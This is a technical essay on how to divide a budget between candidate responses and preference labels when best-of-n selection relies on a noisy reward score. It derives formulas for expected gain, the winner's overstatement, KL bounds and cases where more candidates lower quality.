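# How to spend a preference-labelling budget when the best of many responses is picked by a noisy score

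## The problem: labels, scores and picking the best response

A language model usually produces a different response each time it answers the same prompt, and some responses are better than others. In best-of-n selection, a developer draws n candidate responses, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change, so the whole gain comes from the choice. With a perfect score, the developer would always keep the best candidate, but real scores are proxies built from the judgements of people or of an AI judge. Those judgements cost money and are often wrong, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to spend it.

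### From judgements to scores

The usual judgement is a preference label. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI described how they gathered such labels on summaries of Reddit posts. They hired raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling firms, paid them by the hour, trained them on a shared set of summaries, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. Before reading the post, a rater wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean. The rater then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons, and the training set alone took thousands of hours of raters' time.

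Even with that much care, the labels were noisy. Two raters given the same pair agreed 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the subset where they had labelled most. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought only one label per comparison so that it could label more comparisons. These figures are from 2020, and labelling operations may be quite different today.

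To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how raters choose. Nearly everyone uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It had a long life before language models: Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later review, names food technology, marketing research and sports as its main fields of use. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score u, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

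P(A over B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The Bradley-Terry model rests on assumptions about raters, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each rater perceives that utility with some personal bias added, and picks the response whose biased value is higher. If the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is a similar model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*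 (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by treating the scores as random and assuming that their difference is logistic. The standard model of preference labels is therefore already a model of true quality plus error.

The Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions. If two groups of raters want different things from a response, the model can only count their disagreement as error. It also implies that raters almost never make mistakes on easy pairs. When two scores differ by 5, it predicts that the better response will get more than 99% of the votes. People do make mistakes on easy pairs, so *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the better response's share at 95% however wide the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats Bradley-Terry as an approximation that often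 works well, which seems about right.

A reward model is trained on such labels to score responses that no rater has seen. Typically the developer takes a language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains it on the labelled pairs. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total loss, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

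Preference datasets contain far too few comparisons for the simpler approach of estimating each response's score separately, as a chess federation does for its players. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard where people compare language models. The leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A typical reward-modelling dataset compares each response once, giving N/2 comparisons for N responses, while the theoretical minimum for estimating N separate scores grows as N log N. A reward model instead predicts scores from features of the text, so a label on one response informs the scores of similar ones, and the model can also score new responses.

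WebGPT, a question-answering system that OpenAI built on GPT-3 and a text-based web browser, is an early example of using preference labels to train a reward model and then using its scores to pick the best response. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, counted ties as half a vote for each side, and trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons. For each question, the system then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. Picking answers this way required more computation for every question but no further training.

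### Two ways to use a label

In WebGPT the labels came first and the candidates later. A label can also go straight to the candidates under consideration. Suppose a public agency wants one very good answer to a question that thousands of people will read. It draws 20 candidates, has raters score them and publishes the winner. These labels do their work on that one prompt and are then used up. Call this direct scoring. (An AI judge that reads every batch of candidates as it arrives is also doing direct scoring, only at a different price.)

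Preference labels can help with far more questions when they train a reward model than when they score candidates directly. At one label per candidate, WebGPT's 16,000 training labels would have covered best-of-64 selection for 250 questions. As training data, they helped with every question put to the system afterwards. Using a reward model also adds a layer of error. Under direct scoring, the error in a candidate's score is the raters' error on that candidate, and more labels reduce it. A reward model's score for a new response is a prediction, which can be wrong because the labels were noisy, because the training set contained nothing like the response, or because the model learned a bias such as favouring length. Relabelling old pairs reduces only the error from noise. Because a reward model pools many labels, it can in principle be more accurate than any single label behind it, but in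 2020 the 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on all their data was only beginning to approach the accuracy of one human rater.

### What the money can buy

There are four things on the price list:

- more candidates per prompt (n), each of which costs the computation to generate and score it
- more labelled comparisons for training a reward model (M)
- more labels per item (k), where the item is a candidate under direct scoring and a comparison when the labels are for training
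- different raters, such as specialists in place of generalists, or a mixed panel in place of several copies of one AI judge.

The allocation question is which combination of candidates and labels, for a given budget, gives the highest expected true quality of the response that the score picks. Let a candidate cost g and a label cost h. Under direct scoring, one prompt with budget B allows any n and k with n(g + kh) ≤ B. For a reward model that will serve T prompts, the constraint is Mkh + Tng ≤ B, excluding the cost of the training run. Picking from a thousand candidates with worthless scores is no better than picking at random, and a perfect score doesn't help when there is only one candidate. The best allocation lies between these extremes and depends on how quickly the gain grows with n, how quickly accuracy grows with labels, and what a label costs.

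Plant and animal breeders faced this problem long before language models existed. Breeders cannot observe a plant's genetic worth directly, so they measure its yield in a few plots, where soil and weather add error, and keep the best plants. Hazel and Lush (1942), in *The Efficiency of Three Methods of Selection*, judged a method by the genetic improvement it gives per unit of time and effort, which is the same allocation question. The textbook *Principles of Cultivar Development* (2024) still presents the problem as dividing limited resources between creating a population and selecting within it, which correspond here to candidates and labels. The statistician William Cochran worked out much of the mathematics of selection on imperfect measurements in 1951. Later that decade, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser applied similar reasoning to hiring, where the measurement is a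 test and a better test is worth as much as the improvement in decisions it brings. Language model researchers have used best-of-n selection with a learned reward model since about 2020. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare scoring methods, and Nakano's team made it part of their main system a year later. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call it widely used.

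### The additive model and a running example

The simplest description of an imperfect score is

S = R + error.

R is the true quality of a response relative to the average response to the same prompt, and S is its proxy score. Across responses to one prompt, R has standard deviation s. The error in S has mean zero and is independent of R and across responses. For now, both R and the error are normally distributed.

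Two numbers describe the noise. The label-noise ratio c is the error variance of a single label divided by the variance of true quality, so it belongs to the label. The accuracy r is the correlation between S and R among responses to the same prompt, and it belongs to the score, whatever went into it. Under direct scoring with one label per candidate the two are tied together:

r = 1 / sqrt(1 + c).

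With a reward model there is no such shortcut, and someone has to measure r or estimate it from a learning curve.

The running example sets s = 1 and c = 4. The error of a single label then has a standard deviation of 2, twice that of quality, and r = 1/sqrt(5) = 0.447. If one candidate is truly better than another by one standard deviation of quality, and each gets one label, the better one gets the higher label only 64% of the time.

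A winning score also greatly overstates the response's quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this additive model as its simplest account of selection on a proxy. It shows that the expected true quality of a response, given its score, is the score times the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. In the example that share is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, so a candidate that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality only 0.6 points above average, and the other 2.4 points are on average noise. The model also implies that a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues found that this was no longer true under strong selection, so at least one of the model's assumptions fails there.

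They could see the failure only because they had replaced R with something measurable. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model to supply the labels and stand in for true quality, and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as the proxy. Much of the experimental evidence on this subject comes from similar set-ups. It shows how one model's score falls short of another's, and how far that carries over to human judgement is partly an assumption.

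The agreement rates from 2020 allow a rough check on whether c = 4 is realistic. If raters' errors are independent and the additive model holds, two raters should agree on 56% of randomly drawn pairs when c = 4. The observed 72% corresponds to c of about 0.6. That figure understates the noise in comparing samples from a single model, because many of the pairs compared summaries from different systems, or a system's summary with a human-written one, and such pairs are easier to judge. On the hardest pairs, two samples drawn with high randomness from the same trained model, even the researchers agreed only about 65% of the time, which corresponds to c of about 1.2. Errors that raters share would raise their agreement without making them more accurate, so the real noise could be higher still. The running example therefore has noisier labels than the summary comparisons and is closer to a task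 where a single judgement gives little information, but its main advantage is that it keeps the arithmetic simple.

Sriraman and Block raise the more basic question of whether a numerical true reward, R, exists at all when all anyone observes is which of two responses a rater prefers. They point out that multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the selected response unchanged, and they prefer to measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a fresh one. The objection is fair, but it matters less here because, if raters can in principle order the responses to a prompt from worst to best, we can assign the numbers so that R follows a normal curve with s = 1. A response with R = 1 is then one that beats 84% of the model's ordinary responses to that prompt. We still have to assume that the errors are well behaved on that scale, which can turn out to be false.

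## Which kind of accuracy matters for selection

Best-of-n selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so the score needs to rank those responses accurately. A score can be good at telling easy questions from hard ones and still be useless for picking the best of eight answers to one question.

### Correlation within a prompt

To measure r, take the candidates for one prompt and subtract their average proxy score from each score and their average true quality from each quality. Do the same for many other prompts and correlate what is left. In the additive model the result depends on just two variances. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of S and R equals the variance of R, which is s². The variance of S is s² plus the error variance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations and squaring gives

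r² = s² / (s² + error variance).

With s = 1 and an error variance of 4, r² is 0.2 and r is 0.447, as before. r depends on the candidates as well as on the rater. If the same rater, with the same error variance, judged a pool with twice the spread in quality, r would rise to 0.71. A test set with some obviously bad responses therefore overstates how accurate a score will be when a developer uses it to choose among several samples from one good model.

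Adding the same amount to the score of every candidate for a prompt doesn't change which one is picked. If a reward model gives every answer about tax law two extra points, the same answer to a tax question still scores highest. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores also leaves the choice unchanged. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that a reward model only has to get the order right, so an ordinary binary classifier trained on the labels can replace the Bradley-Terry model.

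An offset cancels only if all the candidates share it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality on a five-point scale, and their average ratings ranged from 2.30 for the harshest expert to 3.65 for the most generous. An expert's harshness makes no difference if that expert rates every candidate for a prompt, but if each candidate goes to a different expert, the differences in harshness become part of the error.

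Rescaling the scores with an increasing nonlinear function, such as the exponential, changes the correlation r but not which response is picked. The formulas here therefore apply to scores that are roughly normal on the scale used.

### Why a global correlation can mislead

Developers usually report the global correlation, which pools all responses to all prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how far it can differ from r. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers each. Two answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and a reference score supplied with the data stood in for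 true quality.

The global correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Picking the answer with the highest GPT-5 score recovered 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random pick, where 100% means always getting the answer with the best reference score. The answer GPT-5 scored highest was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick from four.

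The two correlations differ because most of the variance lies between prompts (81% for the reference scores and 74% for GPT-5's). Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 and the reference scores tend to agree on which prompts those are. On these figures, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the global correlation of 0.47. A score that gave every answer its prompt's average reference score would have a global correlation of 0.90, yet it would pick at random among the answers to each prompt. It would also do well on squared error, because it would remove 81% of the variance. In a second test on mathematics problems, where only 30% of the variance in the reference labels lay between prompts, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.30.

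Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the additive model predicts. Let z be a candidate's score in standard deviations above the average for its prompt. If quality and error are both normal, a candidate with score z has expected quality r × s × z, so the winner's expected quality is r × s times the average winning z. With a perfect score, it would be s times the same average, so selection by the noisy score recovers a fraction r of the possible improvement, however many candidates there are. In the running example, one label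 per candidate should recover 44.7%. All five judges came within six percentage points of the prediction, and on the mathematics problems r was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

Results were much worse in the setting closest to ordinary best-of-n selection, where all four candidates came from one model, with an r of 0.29 and recovery of only 2.2%. That pilot had just 24 prompts, so this could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the other results.

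### What ties do

In the main test, the prediction was 27% and the result was 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and in 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, both answers got the same score. When several answers share the top score, the choice among them is random.

How much ties reduce recovery depends on whether they fall among the high or low scores. If a judge with only two possible scores gives the higher one to 80% of responses, 68% of pairs tie, and recovery with four candidates is only 0.48 times r. Such a judge mostly rules out bad answers, and on average leaves about three of the four candidates tied for first place. If it gives the higher score to only 20% of responses, 68% of pairs still tie, but recovery is 0.95 times r. GPT-5's recovery was between these, at 0.79 times r.

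GPT-5 gave most answers to a given prompt the same few scores, which was probably a larger problem than the 20-level scale itself. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. If GPT-5 had used the 20 levels evenly, about 5% of pairs would have tied. In a 500-prompt sample, scoring each answer five times and averaging reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%.

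Another way to break ties is to ask the judge which of two answers is better. Landesberg tried this with the same GPT-5 judge, using it to pick the better answer in each of 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied and recovery was 21.1%, compared with 3.9% and 61.2% when it compared them directly. (Both recovery figures are higher because of 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad.) GPT-5 could evidently distinguish between many answers that it scored equally, since its direct comparisons were right on 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs where its scores tied but the reference scores differed.

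Comparisons lost this advantage in a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared every pair. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with four separate scores and 12.3% with six comparisons, which also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The absolute numbers deserve little weight, because the samples had only 100 and 40 prompts and GPT-5's 79.8% is far from its 21.0% in the main test. A developer considering a switch to comparisons should first try both formats on the actual task.

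### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

Reward-model benchmarks mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order. When quality and error are both normal, pairwise accuracy within a prompt follows directly from r:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived this relation as an integral and solved it numerically, though it has the closed form above. An r of 0.447 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 64.8%, and an r of 0.70 to 74.7%. Pairwise accuracy makes a score look better than it is because even a worthless score gets 50%.

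Outside the normal model, pairwise accuracy predicts less closely how well selection works. Mixing up the two worst candidates lowers accuracy as much as mixing up the two best, although only the second mistake is likely to change which response is picked. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, then measured how much of the possible gain in gold reward best-of-n selection achieved with each proxy. Proxies with higher pairwise accuracy generally did better, but results could differ considerably between proxies with similar accuracy. Stronger selection lowered the gold reward for nearly every proxy with some gold models, but hardly ever with others.

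The same experiments suggest that calibration is a poor guide to selection. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that responses it gives a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred 70% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' tests with five responses per prompt, calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the outcome of best-of-n selection, compared with 0.66 for both pairwise accuracy and within-prompt correlation.

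The rescaling argument predicts this. Doubling every score makes a calibrated reward model badly overconfident but doesn't change which responses it picks. Improving calibration can also leave selection nearly unchanged. When Landesberg recalibrated the five judges with a non-decreasing function of their scores, the global correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

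### Three sources of error

How much more labels help depends on where the error in the proxy score comes from.

**Random label noise** is the variation in labels that would appear if the same rater judged the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this directly in a small sample. Participants judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Each person was judging for themselves, so differences in taste between raters cannot explain the changes.

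AI judges' decisions also contain random noise. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the language model Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from a standard set of chat questions.

More labels do reduce this error. Under direct scoring, averaging k independent labels divides its variance by k. In reward-model training, new comparisons also help average it out.

**Estimation error** comes from having too few comparisons, or comparisons in the wrong places, and would remain even if every label were correct. Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in a reward model's predicted preference probabilities. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks with the number of comparisons M as

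M^(−q/(q + d)),

where d is the number of features that describe a response and q is larger when the true reward is a smoother function of those features. If q equals d, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. If d is nine times q, it takes about a thousand times as many. Language models describe text with thousands of features, so the bound promises very little if taken literally, and a measured learning curve is a much better guide.

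New comparisons reduce estimation error, but it matters whether their responses resemble the ones the reward model will later score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives one error bound for when they do, and another for a method that handles the mismatch when they don't by reweighting the training comparisons to match the later responses.

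**Systematic bias** is error in a consistent direction, such as a preference for long or confident answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions can produce such bias and that a reward model will learn it. The paper supports this with results from other kinds of supervised learning and does not measure the effect on preference data, but the logic is sound. More labels from the same raters give a more precise estimate of what those raters prefer, including their bias. If the bias has variance b² among the candidates for a prompt, r cannot exceed s/sqrt(s² + b²), however many labels the developer buys. Only different raters, better instructions or a correction for the bias can raise that limit.

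It is hard to tell noise from bias by looking at disagreement between raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five people judged each pair of responses, and found that raters had clearly opposed preferences on 24% of the pairs. Some of that is carelessness, and some is people wanting different things. If true quality means the average preference of some population, asking more people from that population reduces the error from both. If it means an expert's judgement, a crowd that consistently wants something else is biased, and a larger crowd won't reduce that bias.

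### From agreement rates to the noise ratio

Researchers describe label noise as a share of flipped labels, a noise scale in the Bradley-Terry model, or an agreement rate between raters. All three convert to c if the errors are independent and the pairs are drawn at random from one model's responses to a prompt.

In the additive model, a rater who compares two responses puts them in the wrong order with probability

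flip rate = arctan(√c)/π, so that c = tan²(π × flip rate).

For c = 4 the flip rate is arctan(2)/π, or 35.2%.

The Bradley-Terry model can also include a noise scale β, which divides the difference between two scores before the formula turns it into a probability. Its logistic noise has variance π²β²/3, while the difference between two labels in the additive model has error variance 2cs². Setting the two variances equal gives β = s × sqrt(6c)/π, which is 1.56 for the running example. The match is approximate because logistic noise has a different shape. At that scale, the Bradley-Terry flip rate is about 34%. In a standard Bradley-Terry model, where β is fixed at 1, the same noise level corresponds to true scores for responses to one prompt with a standard deviation of only 0.64.

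| Noise ratio c | Accuracy r of one label | Flip rate | Agreement between two raters | Bradley-Terry scale β (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 14.8% | 79.5% | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 19.6% | 73.2% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 30.4% | 60.8% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 35.2% | 56.4% | 1.56 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 39.2% | 53.5% | 2.21 |

The flip rate is lower than the rate at which two raters disagree, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites about 25% as a realistic disagreement rate among human labellers. That makes c only about 0.4, whereas c would be 1 if a quarter of labels were wrong.

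Experiments that flip a fixed share of labels at random also differ somewhat from real noise, because real mistakes cluster on close pairs, where they do less harm.

Recent agreement rates vary widely with the task. At the low end, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time. This corresponds to a c of about 4.3, so the running example is realistic for at least one kind of judgement.

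At the other end, agreement was close to 80% on 300 general pairs in *TaP* (2025). It was about the same in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where annotators compared legal answers using a detailed rubric. Agreement of 80% corresponds to a c of about 0.24.

The higher figures call for some scepticism, because dataset builders often remove disagreement before they report agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected ratings from up to five annotators per response, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. It reports that these steps and other quality checks raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that improvement is real, because some annotators are careless. But keeping the three closest of five ratings would raise agreement even if all five were random.

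To get a usable estimate of c, a developer should have two raters independently judge a few hundred pairs from the model and prompts in question, and count every label. With 300 pairs and an observed agreement of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so c could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 6.

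## How the gain grows with the number of candidates

If quality and error are both normal, picking the best of n candidates by a noisy score raises expected quality by r × s × a_n, where a_n is the average of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. The score's accuracy, r, depends on the labels, and s depends on how much the model's responses to a prompt vary in quality. Only a_n depends on the number of candidates, and it grows slowly.

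### Deriving the formula

In the additive model, a single candidate's expected quality is its score S times r², the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. The standard deviation of S is s/r, so a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has S = z × s/r and an expected quality of r² × z × s/r = r × s × z.

Now let n candidates compete. The selection rule uses only the scores, and the other candidates' scores carry no information about this candidate's error. A score of a given size therefore predicts the same quality whether or not it wins. Selection changes only how large the score tends to be, and the winning z averages a_n, so

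expected gain = r × s × a_n.

For two candidates, a_n is 1/sqrt(π), or about 0.564. For more candidates, it must be computed by numerical integration. The last two columns below show the formulas' results for the running example, with s = 1 and c = 4.

| n | a_n | sqrt(2 log n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.665 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
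| 8 | 1.424 | 2.039 | 3.18 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 2.355 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 2.070 | 2.633 | 4.63 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 2.884 | 5.24 | 1.05 |

The second candidate adds 0.564 to a_n, but the seventeenth adds only 0.028. The gain is also proportional to r, so a developer can raise it by improving r, which is often the only practical way beyond the first few candidates. In the running example, doubling r would double the gain at n = 16 from 0.79 to 1.58. Reaching 1.58 without improving r would take about 3,000 candidates.

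The third column, sqrt(2 log n), is a common approximation to a_n and also an upper bound on it, where log is the natural logarithm. For any positive t, exp(t × largest z) is at most the sum of exp(t × z) over all n candidates, and that sum has expected value n × exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives a_n ≤ (log n)/t + t/2, and choosing t = sqrt(2 log n) gives the bound. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same argument to bound how much any given number of training comparisons can add to quality.

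At practical values of n, the bound is much too high. It is double the true value for two candidates and still 23% too high for 64. It also understates how fast the gain grows. Going from 2 to 64 candidates multiplies the gain by 4.2 but the bound by only 2.4. Budget calculations should therefore use a_n itself.

### Why the winner disappoints

The winner's score averages a_n × s/r, which under direct scoring with one label is s × sqrt(1 + c) × a_n. Its true quality averages only s × a_n/sqrt(1 + c). The difference is the overstatement:

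overstatement = s × a_n × c/sqrt(1 + c).

With c = 4 and n = 16, the winner scores 3.95 but has a true value of 0.79, so 3.16 of its apparent advantage is error. Each label is unbiased before selection, but selection introduces bias because a candidate with an error in its favour is more likely to win.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler named it in *The optimizer's curse* (2006), which studies decisions where an analyst estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three investments are all worth nothing, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of $1 million. The highest of the three estimates will be about $850,000 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

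The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more in true quality. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some wrong simulation figures in the original paper but left this finding unchanged, and the formula above agrees with it. If the standard deviation of the label error stays at 2 while the spread in quality doubles to s = 2, the overstatement at n = 16 falls from 3.16 to 2.50.

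Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Here that means multiplying the winner's score by r², or one fifth. This corrects the forecast from 3.95 to 0.79 but does not change which candidate ranks first.

The winner from a larger pool can be better than the winner from a smaller one even when its score overstates its quality by more. In the running example, increasing the pool from 16 to 64 candidates raises the overstatement from 3.16 to 4.19, but it also raises true quality from 0.79 to 1.05. A widening gap between proxy score and measured quality is therefore not evidence of overoptimization, in which true quality falls as selection gets stronger. Detecting overoptimization requires measuring true quality at several values of n.

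### How far selection moves the responses

Papers on this subject often plot quality against KL divergence instead of the number of candidates, n. KL divergence measures how much the selected responses differ from the model's ordinary ones. It is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each one.

For best-of-n this average has a simple form. Let u be a response's score quantile, the share of the model's responses to that prompt that score lower. A response at quantile u wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all fall below it, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so selection multiplies the likelihood of a response at quantile u by n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor is log n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average log u, and the winner's average log u is −1/n. Hence

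KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) points out that this formula is an upper bound on the KL and is exact only under some assumptions. Gao and colleagues, who credited the formula to Stiennon's team, treated it as exact for every n. If a model gives the same answer every time, for example, selection changes nothing, so the true KL is zero whatever n is. The formula is a good approximation when responses are long and varied and few scores are tied.

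KL also limits the gain. If quality is normal among the model's ordinary responses, then no selection method can achieve more than

gain ≤ s × sqrt(2 KL).

Aouad and colleagues give a short proof. For any function f of a response, the average of f after selection is at most KL plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) before selection, because the difference between the two sides is itself a KL divergence and so cannot be negative. If R is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of exp(tR) is exp(t²s²/2), so taking f = tR with t > 0 gives t × gain ≤ KL + t²s²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = sqrt(2 KL)/s gives gain ≤ s × sqrt(2 KL).

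| n | KL | sqrt(2 KL) | a_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

With a perfect score, best-of-n achieves a gain within about 10% of the limit at every n in the table. A noisy score gives a fraction r of that gain at the same KL.

The corresponding bound for quality on a scale from 0 to 1 is much weaker. If ordinary responses are spread evenly over that scale, Aminian and colleagues' version limits the average quality after selection to 0.5 + sqrt(KL/2). This limit is above the maximum possible quality of 1 when n is 4 or more, so it is uninformative in that range.

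### When more candidates make things worse

The quantile argument works without any normal distributions. Let Q(u) be the mean true quality of responses at score quantile u. The winner's quantile has density n × u^(n−1), so the expected quality of the winner is

V(n) = integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this identity, which they credit to earlier work by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues. The curve Q contains everything about a score that matters for best-of-n. In the Gaussian model, Q(u) is r × s × z(u), where z(u) is the standard normal value at quantile u. Integrating it gives r × s × a_n again.

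The value of one more candidate also has a simple form:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = integral of u^n × (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current best. The probability that all n existing candidates are below quantile u is u^n, and the probability that the new one is above it is 1 − u. When the new candidate wins, the result changes by the difference in Q between the old best and the new one. Both factors are positive, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. At large n, that fall has to be near u = 1, because u^n × (1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1).

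A score might rank mathematics answers so that those below the median are wrong, those from the median to the 99th percentile are right, and the top 1% are wrong again, perhaps because one kind of bad argument looks convincing. Best-of-n then returns a right answer if at least one candidate lands above the median and none lands in the top 1%. The chance of this is 0.99^n − 0.5^n, which rises from 49% for one candidate to 93% for six, then falls to 85% for 16 and 53% for 64. Yet the score ranks a right answer above a wrong one 98% of the time, so it would do very well on a benchmark of pairwise accuracy.

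Such downturns are evidently real but uncommon for n up to 32. Gui and colleagues looked for them in public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five tasks. They paired each task with each of 13 reward models and, in each of the 65 cases, compared the share of correct answers in the top-scoring eighth with the overall share. The top eighth was worse in six cases, all on the same set of programming tasks. In one of the six, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, accuracy fell as soon as a second candidate was added, and at n = 32 the selected answers were correct 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less often than random ones.

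Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the top-eighth measure at predicting where limiting n would help, so constructed cases like the 98% score may be rarer in practice than the theory allows. But the comparison is not very precise because there were so few failures.

A developer can estimate the curve up to n = K from one pool of K candidates per prompt if their true quality is known. The developer sorts the pool by score, then averages the true quality of each subset's top-scoring candidate over all subsets of size n. With four candidates and n = 2, for example, the top-scoring candidate wins in three of the six pairs, the next wins in two and the third wins in one. Extending the curve beyond K is unreliable because a fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores changes the result at n = 32 by at most about 3% of the range of quality, but could dominate it at n = 1,000.

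### Testing the assumptions

The formula r × s × a_n assumes that quality is normally distributed. This assumption matters less than one might expect, except when answers are simply right or wrong, because then no choice of scale makes quality normal. If 30% of a model's answers are right, a perfect score picks a right one from n candidates with probability 1 − 0.7^n. That is 99.7% at n = 16, so more candidates can add at most 0.3 percentage points, but the formula would predict further gains.

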